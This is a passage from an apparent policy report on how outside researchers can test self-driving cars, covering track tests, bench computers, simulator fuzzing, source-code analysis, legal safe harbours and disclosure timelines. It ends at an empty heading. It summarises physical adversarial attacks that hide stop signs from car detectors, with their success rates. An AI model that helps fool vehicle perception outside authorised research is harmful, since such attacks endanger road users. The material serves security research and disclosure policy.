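People with no access to a car's systems can still find a serious driving failure if they see enough of its driving. After a driverless Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed footage from cameras on its buses. It found that Waymo cars had illegally passed them 20 times since August 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had reported none of these incidents. The cameras also showed that violations continued after Waymo recalled 3,000 vehicles in December and updated their software. Education Week (2026) reported that the total reached 23.

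Nobody could tell from the footage why the cars had failed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo passed a school bus whose stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that a remote worker in Michigan had answered "No" to a prompt before the car set off again. A witness would have seen only the car's movements and might have blamed its software alone.

Passengers can see a little more. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) discuss a video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking its road. They suspected the planner because the screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but they could not confirm this because there was no official report on the cause.

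Observers can't easily find other kinds of flaw. A passenger can try the cabin screen and the app but can't easily reach the computers behind them. Anyone who alters a sign in front of a robotaxi in traffic puts bystanders at risk, so a company that invites observers should forbid them to provoke reactions from its cars. It can make their reports more useful by sending back a short extract from the car's log for each serious incident, showing what the car detected and whether remote staff took part.

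### Owning or borrowing a car

A researcher with a car can test an input attack properly by repeating an encounter and changing one condition at a time. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published test of this kind on commercially available cars. The team, from the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University, borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars' sign-recognition systems.

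The team chose three attacks that other researchers had already transferred from one detector to another in physical tests. It built two versions of each, using two publicly available detectors as stand-ins for the carmakers' own, which an attacker normally can't inspect. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, with one car doing both, giving five pairings of car and sign. Three attacks in two versions against five pairings made 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times.

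Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests on detectors the attacks were not designed for.

| Attack | Success on other detectors in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
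| RP<sub>2</sub> | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack that did best in laboratory tests never worked on these cars, although its inventors had reported success against one unnamed commercial model. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the inventors had released their code, but errors in the rebuilding are unlikely to explain the failure. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks came close to the published success rates or beat them.

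#### Why most of the attacks failed

Wang and colleagues' main explanation is that the cars store the locations of signs they detect. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it, whereas ordinary tracking, as in the simulated stop-sign tests, usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

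Such a memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise recognise the sign. The chances multiply, as they do for a run of missed frames, so an attack with an 80 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each of six independent stretches of road would succeed 26 per cent of the time. The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because that attack has to work only once. With a 20 per cent chance in each of the six stretches, it would succeed 1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 74 per cent, of the time.

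Wang and colleagues' measure also takes account of the car's speed and how long it must see a sign to remember it. In outdoor tests of the three hiding attacks on research detectors, average success rates were 47.5 to 87.1 per cent on the ordinary measure but 5.2 to 45.1 per cent on this one, even when the attacker knew the detector's internal workings. SIB has both a hiding and a false-sign form. The false-sign attack reached 87.6 per cent on the corresponding measure, against 45.1 per cent for the hiding attack, although the hiding attack had the higher ordinary success rate.

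But memory can't be the whole explanation. One car showed no such memory for stop signs, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the car on which two attacks succeeded did have the memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor, and suggest that carmakers may tune detection differently for different signs. They could not determine the cause because they could not see inside the systems.

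#### Reading the result from both sides

A company told that an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a research detector has good reason to ask for a test on the complete system. Laboratory claims may greatly overstate the danger to real cars. They can also understate it. RP<sub>2</sub> fooled one car in every run of one combination, although it had succeeded less than a fifth of the time in its original transfer tests.

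An outside researcher who sees an attack fail may not know why. The detector may have recognised the altered sign throughout, in which case it is robust against that pattern. Or it may have missed the sign from 20 metres away while the car still relied on a stored detection from 40 metres. In that case, a software update that changes how the car stores detections could make the attack work. The company could distinguish these cases using the car's internal log, so it should offer researchers the relevant extract when it lends them a car.

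The tests took place at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park. An attack counted as a success if the sign failed to appear on the driver's display when it should have; it did not mean that the car drove through a junction. The same attacks might succeed more often at road speed, because the car has less time to recognise a sign and store it in memory. The cars had driver assistance, so the results may not apply to robotaxis with lidar and detailed maps.

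#### Tracks, supervision and time

Wang and colleagues took more than two hours per car to do three runs with each of 14 altered or normal signs. They estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, and the daylight would change too much over that time for a fair comparison. Researchers therefore need enough track time to come back when the light is similar, and the company can reduce wasted visits by agreeing a test plan with them in advance.

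A closed track is also suitable for testing driving failures that would be dangerous in traffic. At the University of Michigan's Mcity site, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software. The car passed tests of two driving skills at several levels of risk, one involving another vehicle and one involving a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The tests demonstrated the method, but two skills are far too few to judge the system. Because the team treated the car as a black box, they couldn't set its speed and had to adjust the other road user's behaviour to the car's instead.

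Track tests can also miss conditions that cause trouble on the road. In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A car park lacks ordinary traffic, and a short test may not reproduce a mistaken answer from remote staff.

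At any track session, a safety driver should be able to stop the car, and the researchers should use soft dummies instead of people. Researchers who own a consumer car can work on it without this supervision while it is parked. Tesla lets its approved researchers alter only vehicles they own or have permission to use. If their work disables a registered car, Tesla will make reasonable efforts to restore its software, but it won't pay for towing.

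### A bench copy of the computers

Running a car's computers on a bench costs much less than buying the car. In *Running Tesla Model 3's Computer on My Desk Using Parts From Crashed Cars*, xdavidhu (2026) describes buying a used unit containing the infotainment and Autopilot computers, which typically costs $200 to $300, and a touchscreen for $175. The cable to connect them was available only as part of an $80 dashboard wiring harness. An earlier attempt to improvise the cable had burned a chip, so xdavidhu bought a second unit. The two units, screen and harness together cost $655 to $855, excluding the power supply and repairs. Robotaxi parts are unlikely to turn up at salvage yards, so an operator would have to lend them to researchers.

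Researchers can search a bench copy of a car's computer for software vulnerabilities without the danger of a moving car. xdavidhu found two network services open on the infotainment computer, one of which accepted only keys signed by Tesla. Tesla gives such a key to researchers who find at least one valid way to gain root control. The key is a permanent certificate that lets them log in as root on their own car, which makes further flaws easier to find.

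Physical access to a self-driving computer can expose the code and data it holds. In *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a 2023 talk for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, researchers showed how they had gained root control of Tesla's Autopilot computer. Its protections had kept competitors from the code and machine-learning models, and outsiders from camera recordings that could help in crash investigations. A company that lends a unit should therefore wipe any recordings of customers, install keys that work on no other car and keep the unit off the live fleet's network. If the unit contains the current driving model, a supervised lab is safer than a loan.

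Researchers who can read the model still need permission. Tesla promises not to bring copyright claims against them for trying to get around a security mechanism, but only if they access no other code.

A bench copy is less useful for studying driving failures because it isn't controlling a car. A researcher can feed it recorded sensor data, but the recording stays the same whatever the computer decides. If the computer brakes, the next frames still show the view from a car that didn't brake. The researcher can check a single detection or prediction this way, but can't find out whether an error would have led to a crash.

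### A simulator with recorded drives

In a simulator, the car slows when the stack brakes, and the sensors' view changes to match. Researchers can also stage collisions without hurting anyone and run far more tests than on a track. They often look for failures by fuzzing, a software security technique in which a program repeatedly alters a test, using earlier results to choose changes more likely to cause a failure.

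*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveFuzz, a tool that fuzzes whole driving stacks. It starts with a journey between two points on a simulated map, then adds or changes vehicles, pedestrians, weather and slippery patches. A run counts as a failure if the car crashes, breaks a traffic rule or gets stuck. Otherwise, DriveFuzz scores how recklessly the car drove, for example by measuring hard acceleration, and builds the next tests from the worst-scoring scenarios.

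DriveFuzz found 17 new bugs in Autoware, a widely used open-source driving stack, and 13 in Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program supplied with the CARLA simulator. It needed no source code. It also found three bugs in CARLA itself, nearly a tenth of the total. A company that pays for failures found in its simulator should first check that the driving software caused them, not the simulator.

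#### Zoox's tests of remote guidance

A team at Zoox used fuzzing to test how the company's robotaxis respond to remote guidance. In 2022, Shen and colleagues had found no studies of this channel. When a Zoox car is unsure how to get past an obstacle such as roadworks, a remote operator can suggest a path, but the car still drives itself. *Adversarial Fuzzer for Teleoperation Commands*, a talk by Hu, Gupta and de Nicola (2025) at the Black Hat security conference, described what happened when the team's program altered those suggestions.

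The team produced over 50,000 variants of more than 300 situations by moving the suggested path, changing when the car should start reversing or adding an emergency stop. Three variants led to valid collisions: one as the car left a parking space, one as it reversed into a junction, and one as it turned right with other vehicles nearby. All three happened only in simulation, on outdated software. The slides include a before-and-after comparison headed "System improvement".

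The cause of the collisions is less certain. Conference Intel's *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Resilience*, a third-party summary of the talk, attributes collisions to a subtle bug in the prediction module. Neither the slides nor *Scenario Fuzzer*, the short account of the tool by Hu, de Nicola and colleagues on the team, names a faulty module. Zoox's published material therefore confirms the collisions, but only the summary links them to prediction.

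Simulation matters for finding rare failures because track testing is slow. At the traffic-sign team's pace of about three minutes a run, 50,000 track runs would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. If three in 50,000 random variants lead to a collision, a researcher who tries 42 of them on a track has about a 0.25 per cent chance of seeing one. A skilled researcher would not choose tests at random, so the chance may be better, but few people would find these collisions on a track.

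#### From unusual scenarios to a crash rate

A simulator full of dangerous situations is good for finding failures but can give a false idea of how often they happen. Liu and colleagues correct for this by weighting each simulated crash. If the simulator makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as common as it is in real traffic, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, estimates the crash rate in ordinary traffic without simulating billions of miles.

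Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles in their simulated town, compared with about once every 330,000 miles for an average human driver. In separate tests, Autoware passed only six of 14 driving skills. It failed a test case if it collided in any of three runs, and failed a skill if it failed any of that skill's test cases. It did worst when pedestrians or similar road users crossed away from a crosswalk, colliding in 79 per cent of those cases.

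Liu and colleagues found that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and the developers fixed the problem after receiving the report. The results are weak evidence about robotaxis in service, though, because Autoware may not match a commercial system such as Waymo's, as the team acknowledges.

#### Running an outside simulator safely

Researchers using simulators can also report bugs faster than developers deal with them. When Kim and colleagues published their study, the developers had confirmed 10 of the 34 bugs reported. Bu, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported five root causes in *APSFUZZ*, a study of automated parking, and had seen one patched. A company can agree a limit on open reports with researchers, or ask them to group failures by likely cause before submitting them.

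The simulator should run on the company's machines, with researchers connecting remotely. The company can then log every run, which helps staff reproduce failures and notice anyone using the service for another purpose. A competitor with enough inputs and outputs might train an imitation of the driving model, so it makes sense to cap the number of runs and end access after an agreed period. The company should also blur faces and number plates in recorded drives, except where blurring would affect the result.

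### Source code and model weights

Source code lets researchers test specific decisions inside the driving software instead of waiting for a fault to show in how the car drives. This access matters most for testing the planner. *SafePlanner* (2026) notes that most earlier tests treated the driving system as a black box and often ignored how the planner interprets a scenario.

Wan and colleagues showed the value of such access in 2022. Their tool, PlanFuzz, searched for ways that ordinary roadside objects, such as boxes or parked bicycles, could make a planner far too cautious. It measured how close the planner's code was to making the wrong decision, even when the car's behaviour hadn't yet changed, and used that distance to choose the next test. In three planners from Autoware and Baidu's open-source Apollo stack, it found nine previously unknown flaws, and seven of the flaws could make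 the car stop permanently. Manual checks found no false alarms.

Because they had the code, Wan and colleagues could also explain the failures. In one case, Apollo's planner added safety margins around objects beside the road, which made an empty lane appear too narrow for the car. Someone watching from the pavement would have seen only that the car didn't move. When the team replaced key parts of PlanFuzz with simpler versions, the tool took more than 3.5 times as long on average to find the flaws, or failed to find them.

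These planners were hand-written programs. If a company has replaced its planner with a learned model, there may be no line of code that explains a bad decision. Researchers can use the model's weights to work out which details of a scene influence a decision, but that is slower and less certain than reading a rule. The weights can also make an input attack easier to design, so a company should release them only for research that needs them.

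#### AI-assisted code analysis

AI models can now read driving code for a researcher, though checking what they find remains difficult. In *LLMSec-AV*, Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman (2026) used two small open-weight models to look for weaknesses in 161 Autoware functions, then compared the findings with a list of 46 weak spots that Autoware's developers had later fixed. The best run found 35 of them (76 per cent). The same number of findings placed at random in the same code would have matched about 38 per cent. Three conventional code-checking tools found none of the 46, and a fourth found one while raising 1,301 alerts.

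Haque and colleagues used AI models because the danger of a weakness can depend on what the code is for, and conventional tools are not designed to take that into account. A missing check for an invalid number may be harmless in a program that writes logs, but in a steering controller it could send a meaningless command to the wheels. About 18 per cent of the findings the models classified were of kinds that fixed rules can't express, but the study did not establish whether those findings were correct.

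The best run also produced 351 findings, but only about 51 were close to a known weak spot. The other 300 could be new discoveries, false alarms or a mixture. Haque and colleagues used AI-written test programs to try to confirm 187 findings from their runs, but 173 of the programs did not compile and none confirmed a weakness.

A larger team from the same university ran into the same obstacle at 740 places in Autoware's code (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*). Only 652 of the 2,960 AI-written test programs ran. The models often made a program compile by replacing parts of Autoware with simple substitutes, and all 37 crashes occurred in those substitutes. The study confirmed no weaknesses, but this doesn't show that the code was safe, because most of the tests never reached it.

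Both studies used models of 20 to 22 billion parameters, small enough to run on one desktop computer, so their results are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. By May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in critical software with the help of the company's Claude Mythos model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cautioned that the model's rate of false alarms was unknown, and that such models perform best on software resembling the popular open-source projects they trained on. A company's private driving code may differ from those projects.

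Most of the failed test programs lacked the right files, message types or connections to the rest of Autoware. A company that gives researchers its code should therefore also give them a working build and a way to run each module separately. Otherwise they may spend most of their time getting the software to start.

A company could give researchers a list of the outside libraries and versions it uses, which is much less sensitive than its code. Researchers could then look for known vulnerabilities in those libraries without seeing how the car plans its route. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examined Autoware, Apollo and openpilot for flaws in outside libraries as well as in their own code.

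Researchers who need to see the code should work on company machines, either on site or through a logged remote connection that prevents copying. Their access can be limited to one module for a few weeks. If a researcher has a single precise question, a company engineer can run the analysis and return the answer, which takes staff time but keeps the code private.

### One prediction fault at each level

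A fault in Zoox's robotaxis, separate from its fuzzing results, helps to compare the levels. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, without injuries. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), which Zoox submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the fault. When a car edged out of a driveway and stopped, the software of a Zoox travelling at more than 40 mph could predict with too much confidence that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi could then plan its path around that prediction and fail to avoid a collision. The recall covered the software on 270 vehicles.

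An outside researcher who suspected this fault before the crash might have stood on the pavement and filmed several robotaxis reacting badly to cars that had stopped at the end of a driveway. With enough footage, they could have shown a pattern and perhaps noticed that it occurred only on fast roads. But they could not have told whether the cause was a wrong prediction, a missed detection or a poor plan. A passenger who saw the other car on the cabin screen would have had some evidence that the robotaxi had detected it.

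Zoox has never sold its robotaxis, so the company would have had to lend the researcher one. The researcher could then have repeated the encounter on a closed track using a soft dummy vehicle. Testing each combination of five speeds and three stopping points three times would have taken 45 runs, enough to show roughly which conditions produced the fault, but not which module was responsible.

On a bench copy, the researcher could have replayed sensor data from one of these encounters. If the messages between modules were readable, they might have shown a predicted path for the other car crossing the lane while that car stood still. That would be good evidence that the prediction was wrong, but not that it caused the dangerous movement. If the messages were encrypted, the bench copy would have added almost nothing.

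A simulator would have let the researcher test the cause directly. They could replace the wrong prediction with what the other car actually did, leave everything else unchanged and run the scene again. If the robotaxi then avoided the collision, the prediction was responsible. They could also vary the speed. Two days after the crash, Zoox confirmed through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph. It then resumed driverless service in areas with lower maximum speeds.

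A researcher would need the code, the weights and probably the training data to find out why the model was so confident. Perhaps it had seen too few cars that crept forward and then stopped, or had learned to rely too heavily on its own vehicle's speed. Zoox confirmed the root cause on 11 April and finished updating the fleet on 17 April, but the recall report does not explain the overconfidence or why it depended on speed. A researcher with a good simulator could have learned roughly as much as the report discloses.

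Outsiders can write a useful report on a fault like this one without the source code. A simulator that displays detections, predicted paths and the planned path would let them show what went wrong and under what conditions, and the company's engineers could look for the cause in the model. The company can reserve access to code and weights for questions researchers can't answer with the simulator, and offer that access first to those whose earlier reports were confirmed, much as Tesla does with root access.

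## Writing the legal and disclosure rules

Researchers may still break the law when they test a car or bench computer that a company has lent them. In the United States, most of the legal risk comes from two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, which include the software in a car. A company can remove much of this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. It must also decide when researchers may publish their findings.

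### The law without a company's permission

The CFAA is the main law that US prosecutors use against computer crime, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. People who test their own cars can argue that they authorised the access themselves, but that argument doesn't extend to the carmaker's servers, which a connected car contacts constantly.

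In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The announcement is now in the department's web archive, under a general warning that archived information may be outdated, and the department can change a charging policy without a new law. The policy also doesn't affect civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a company can still sue.

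Copyright law offers researchers firmer protection. Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts temporary exemptions to section 1201. The current exemption for security research, published in the Federal Register (2024), took effect on 28 October 2024. It lets researchers bypass the digital locks on a device they have lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorised the work. The work must be solely for good-faith security research, in an environment designed to avoid harming anyone, and the results must be used mainly to improve security or safety. Meeting these conditions is not a defence under the CFAA.

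Someone who buys a used Tesla computer and studies it on a desk fits the exemption well. A robotaxi passenger would need the operator's authorisation, because paying for a ride isn't acquiring the car.

The exemption may not cover research into driving failures, because it applies to testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a car that misjudges a cyclist in heavy rain may have neither. An owner who breaks a digital lock to find out why may have to rely on other exemptions. One covers the diagnosis, repair and lawful modification of a vehicle. Another lets owners, lessees and people acting for them obtain and share a vehicle's operational data; IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) lists it as new that year. Both exclude programs accessed through a separate subscription service, and it is unclear whether that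 exclusion would apply to the driver assistance some carmakers sell by subscription.

Input attacks that leave the car's software alone carry less risk under these two laws. In 2024 the Copyright Office found that common AI testing methods, such as prompt injection, do not by themselves violate section 1201, although the Librarian denied a separate exemption for AI research (Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*). By the same reasoning, showing a camera a misleading sign probably doesn't break a digital lock. But altering a real road sign is an offence in many places, and a carmaker's promise doesn't make it legal.

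The research exemption lasts until October 2027 and will probably continue. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that its head intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Renewal would extend the research exemption to October 2030.

Researchers still receive legal threats despite the exemption. Blaze and Bellovin (2026), in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, declared under penalty of perjury that copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation over research on voting systems in the previous three years. They also knew of software makers who had threatened journalists for reporting on security research. Their evidence isn't about cars, and they were asking for the exemption to continue. But a threat can stop a project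 even if the researcher would win in court, so researchers have good reason to get a company's promise in writing.

### Tesla's safe harbour, clause by clause

Tesla promises researchers who follow its guidelines that it will not take legal action against them or ask the police to investigate them. It makes more specific promises to researchers it has approved.

| Clause | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
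|---|---|---|
| Authorised access | Tesla treats access to computers on a registered vehicle as authorised under the CFAA | Tesla's servers, other people's cars and other companies' computers |
| Copyright | Tesla will not bring a DMCA claim against a researcher who gets round a security mechanism | Researchers who access "any other code or binaries", and claims by suppliers that own some of the software |
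| Warranty | Software changes made for research do not void a registered car's warranty | Damage that those changes cause |
| Seven-day limit | Researchers can report a flaw that reaches beyond the registered car and keep their protection | Anyone who reports it more than 168 hours after identifying it |
| Named systems | Research on the security of infotainment, the gateway, Tesla-developed control units and energy products | Control units made by suppliers, and tests of how the car drives |

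The access clause is the most valuable. An offence under the CFAA generally depends on a lack of authorisation, so Tesla's statement that it authorised the access would rule out a lawsuit by Tesla and weaken a prosecution. But the statement can't bind prosecutors or stop a telecoms company from suing over its own network.

The clause applies to a computer "on a research-registered vehicle", and a used unit on a desk isn't on any vehicle. Someone working on such a unit would have to rely on Tesla's general promise and the copyright exemption. They would also need to be careful with stored files, because the guidelines forbid access to others' data and a computer from a crashed car may still hold the previous owner's recordings.

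The limit in the copyright clause is hard to interpret. "Other" code presumably means anything outside the named systems, but researchers who gain root control of the Autopilot computer may also find the driving model there. Tesla does not explain whether they would lose their protection by opening that file. The federal exemption fills part of this gap because it contains no list of approved programs and applies to section 1201 claims by suppliers as well as by Tesla.

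The seven-day limit is reasonable in principle, since a flaw that reaches beyond one car may affect every car, but it is unclear when the seven days begin. Suppose a researcher discovers on Monday that a server accepts an old key from their own car, and on Friday suspects that it would accept one from any car. Either day could count as the day they identified the flaw. Tesla also asks for a proof of concept and enough detail to reproduce the flaw, which can take more than a week to prepare. A better rule would let researchers meet the deadline with a short warning and send the evidence later.

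The restriction to named systems matters most for the driving stack. Tesla's promises apply only to researchers who follow its guidelines, so someone who tests the car's response to an altered sign may lose legal protection and has no prospect of payment. Waymo gives outsiders no permission to test its cars and warns riders that tampering may lead to legal action. A company that wants invited researchers to study driving decisions therefore can't simply copy an existing safe harbour for software vulnerabilities.

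Tesla can also unregister a vehicle at any time. The guidelines do not state whether the researcher would get notice, or whether work already under way would remain protected.

### When researchers may publish

Lucid Motors forbids researchers to release any information about the vulnerabilities they find, with no end date. Tesla asks for a reasonable time to correct a flaw before anything becomes public. Tesla's rule is fairer to researchers, but it sets no deadline, so the two sides may disagree about whether four months, for example, is reasonable.

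Google also asks for reasonable notice, and pays only if researchers give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote, "We buy bugs, not silence". They say Google does not try to control which issues researchers disclose or how, and often comments on drafts that researchers choose to share. Google takes the same approach in all its reward programmes. Those programmes don't cover Waymo's cars, so the policy doesn't show how Alphabet would treat a researcher who wanted to publish a flaw in the Waymo Driver.

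#### What permanent confidentiality costs

Researchers who can never publish lose the recognition that might make up for a smaller bounty. They also lose their only leverage if the company handles a report badly. For example, if staff reject a valid report as out of scope, the researcher gets no money and must still keep quiet.

The company's competitors may lose more when a finding stays private, because carmakers often buy sensors, chips and software from the same suppliers. If a researcher finds that a lidar unit accepts false laser pulses, and only one of the supplier's customers learns of it, the others will continue to sell cars with the weakness. Tesla reserves the right to pass such reports to the supplier or outside project concerned without consulting the researcher further. This informs someone who can fix the part, but researchers lose some control over who knows what they found.

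When a company keeps flaws secret, passengers, pedestrians and cyclists can't take precautions or tell whether it fixes them in a month or leaves them for years. Other researchers also can't check whether a fix works or test the same attack on another make of car.

#### What early publication risks

Publishing too soon can endanger the same people, because a printable sign pattern may keep working until every car has the retrained model. That risk justifies delaying publication but not banning it permanently.

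Researchers can also warn people about an attack without telling them how to carry it out. They could publish the affected software versions, the conditions and the car's reaction, but withhold the pattern itself until the fix has reached most cars. Other researchers can't reproduce the result without the pattern, but the company could partly solve this problem by sharing it privately with a few independent laboratories.

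### How AI companies write their policies

Most AI companies have not settled these questions in public. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, taken from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They searched security.txt files, bounty platforms and the web, and found 168 documents. They recorded which of 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, each document contained.

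Of the 264 companies, 36 per cent had no reporting channel, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. About 40 per cent ran a bug bounty. Piao and colleagues identified ten companies with private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. Ten is a minimum, because the search could not detect programmes that leave no public trace.

Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of those that did not. This doesn't show that adding AI to a policy leads a company to add legal protection, because the companies that mentioned AI tended to have fuller policies in general, and many were large model developers with experienced security teams. The study counted safe harbours but didn't assess whether they would protect anyone. Only 9 per cent of the policies that didn't mention AI named specific laws, so Tesla's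 references to the CFAA and the DMCA are more precise than most.

The companies' choices of scope resemble those of carmakers. Every policy that mentioned flaws giving access to data or bypassing authorisation accepted them, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted those. Four of the five that mentioned adversarial examples, the closest equivalent to an altered road sign, accepted them, though five policies are too few to show a trend. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, yet only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of them. Carmakers' policies leave a similar gap for cars that drive badly without being attacked.

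The sample consists mainly of companies that sell AI models, applications and development tools, so its percentages can't be applied to carmakers. Two researchers separately coded a subset of the AI-related passages and agreed closely, which makes the counts fairly reliable as a description of the policies. The counts don't show how companies treat people who submit reports.

#### One report for several recipients

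Even a company with a clear policy may not pass a finding to others that need it. In the FLARE-AI project's survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers didn't know where to report AI flaws. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure and only three let people report anonymously. The project found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect several models.

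They propose an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which needs special handling because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Their answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can fill 30. The software then produces a file in a standard machine-readable format, and the reporter chooses which developers, coordinators and incident databases receive it. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves.

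Longpre and colleagues consulted experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team changed confusing terms and added missing options in response. The team designed the form for general-purpose AI and has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

A standard reporting form would still suit self-driving cars. The question about bad intent distinguishes an input attack from a driving failure, and a standard file could go to the carmaker, the sensor supplier and the supplier's other customers at once. A carmaker would need to add fields for speed, light, weather and software version. Invited researchers could use the form only if their confidentiality agreement allowed it, so a company that supports sharing has to include that permission in the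 agreement.

### When the company doesn't respond

A researcher whose report goes unanswered can ask a mediator for help. The Automotive Security Research Group (ASRG) offers this service for vehicles. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy & Process* (2026), in effect since 18 November 2026, researchers should normally contact the manufacturer first. ASRG gets involved if the manufacturer has no channel or stops replying, if the researcher wants to remain anonymous, or if either side would benefit from an independent check. It can also assign a CVE identifier, even without the manufacturer's help.

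| Time since the report to ASRG | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | ASRG receives the report and begins checking it |
| Within five business days | The manufacturer should acknowledge it |
| Day 30 | ASRG sends a reminder if there is still no reply |
| Day 40 | ASRG contacts other people at the manufacturer |
| Day 50 | ASRG begins preparing to publish |
| Day 90 | ASRG publishes the flaw and, if asked, credits the researcher |

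The timetable removes a company's incentive to ignore a report, since not responding no longer prevents publication. The 90 days begin when ASRG takes the report, so a researcher who has already waited two months for the company would wait about five months in total, which is a long time if the flaw could injure someone.

ASRG's policy covers connected vehicles, embedded systems, apps, servers and communication protocols, but excludes physical attacks that require taking something apart, which would rule out some work on bench computers. The policy does not mention driving decisions, so it is unclear whether ASRG would accept a report about an altered sign. ASRG also can't release invited researchers from a confidentiality agreement they have signed. If the agreement doesn't allow mediation, a researcher who turns to ASRG may breach it.

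### What a company must report to regulators

A confidentiality agreement between a company and a researcher doesn't remove the company's duties to regulators. Under Part 573 of the US vehicle-safety regulations, a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, however it learned of the defect. It can't avoid this duty simply by refusing to reach a conclusion when the evidence of a defect is strong.

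Past recalls show that this duty can apply to both software vulnerabilities and driving failures. Fiat Chrysler issued a software recall in 2015 after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. Zoox's recall over its prediction fault involved no attacker. Input attacks are harder to classify. A camera that misses a slightly dirty stop sign may well be defective, but it is less clear that a car is defective if it fails only when somebody has printed a pattern designed to fool it.

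NHTSA publishes recall reports, so a company can't promise researchers or suppliers that a defect will stay secret if it leads to a recall. Many findings will never lead to one. A flaw that fools a single detector but doesn't change the car's movement is unlikely to count as a safety defect, and the company makes the initial judgement itself.

UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. Manufacturers must monitor cyber-attacks, threats and vulnerabilities affecting their vehicles. At least once a year, they must report the results, including relevant information about new attacks, to the authority that approved the vehicle type and confirm that their protections still work. The report could therefore include a serious vulnerability found through a private bounty, but it would not include an ordinary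 driving failure, because the regulation deals with cyber threats.

These duties apply to the manufacturer, not to researchers, but a researcher who believes the company is hiding a safety defect can contact NHTSA directly. US law also offers financial awards to employees and contractors of carmakers and suppliers whose information leads to large penalties, though it is unclear whether an invited bounty researcher would count as a contractor. The bounty agreement should explicitly permit contact with regulators, because a clause that appears to forbid it could discourage a researcher from reporting a defect, even if a court would refuse to enforce the clause. Sending a report through FLARE-AI is not a substitute for contacting regulators, since Longpre and colleagues did not design it to meet regulators' reporting requirements.

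### Terms for an invited programme

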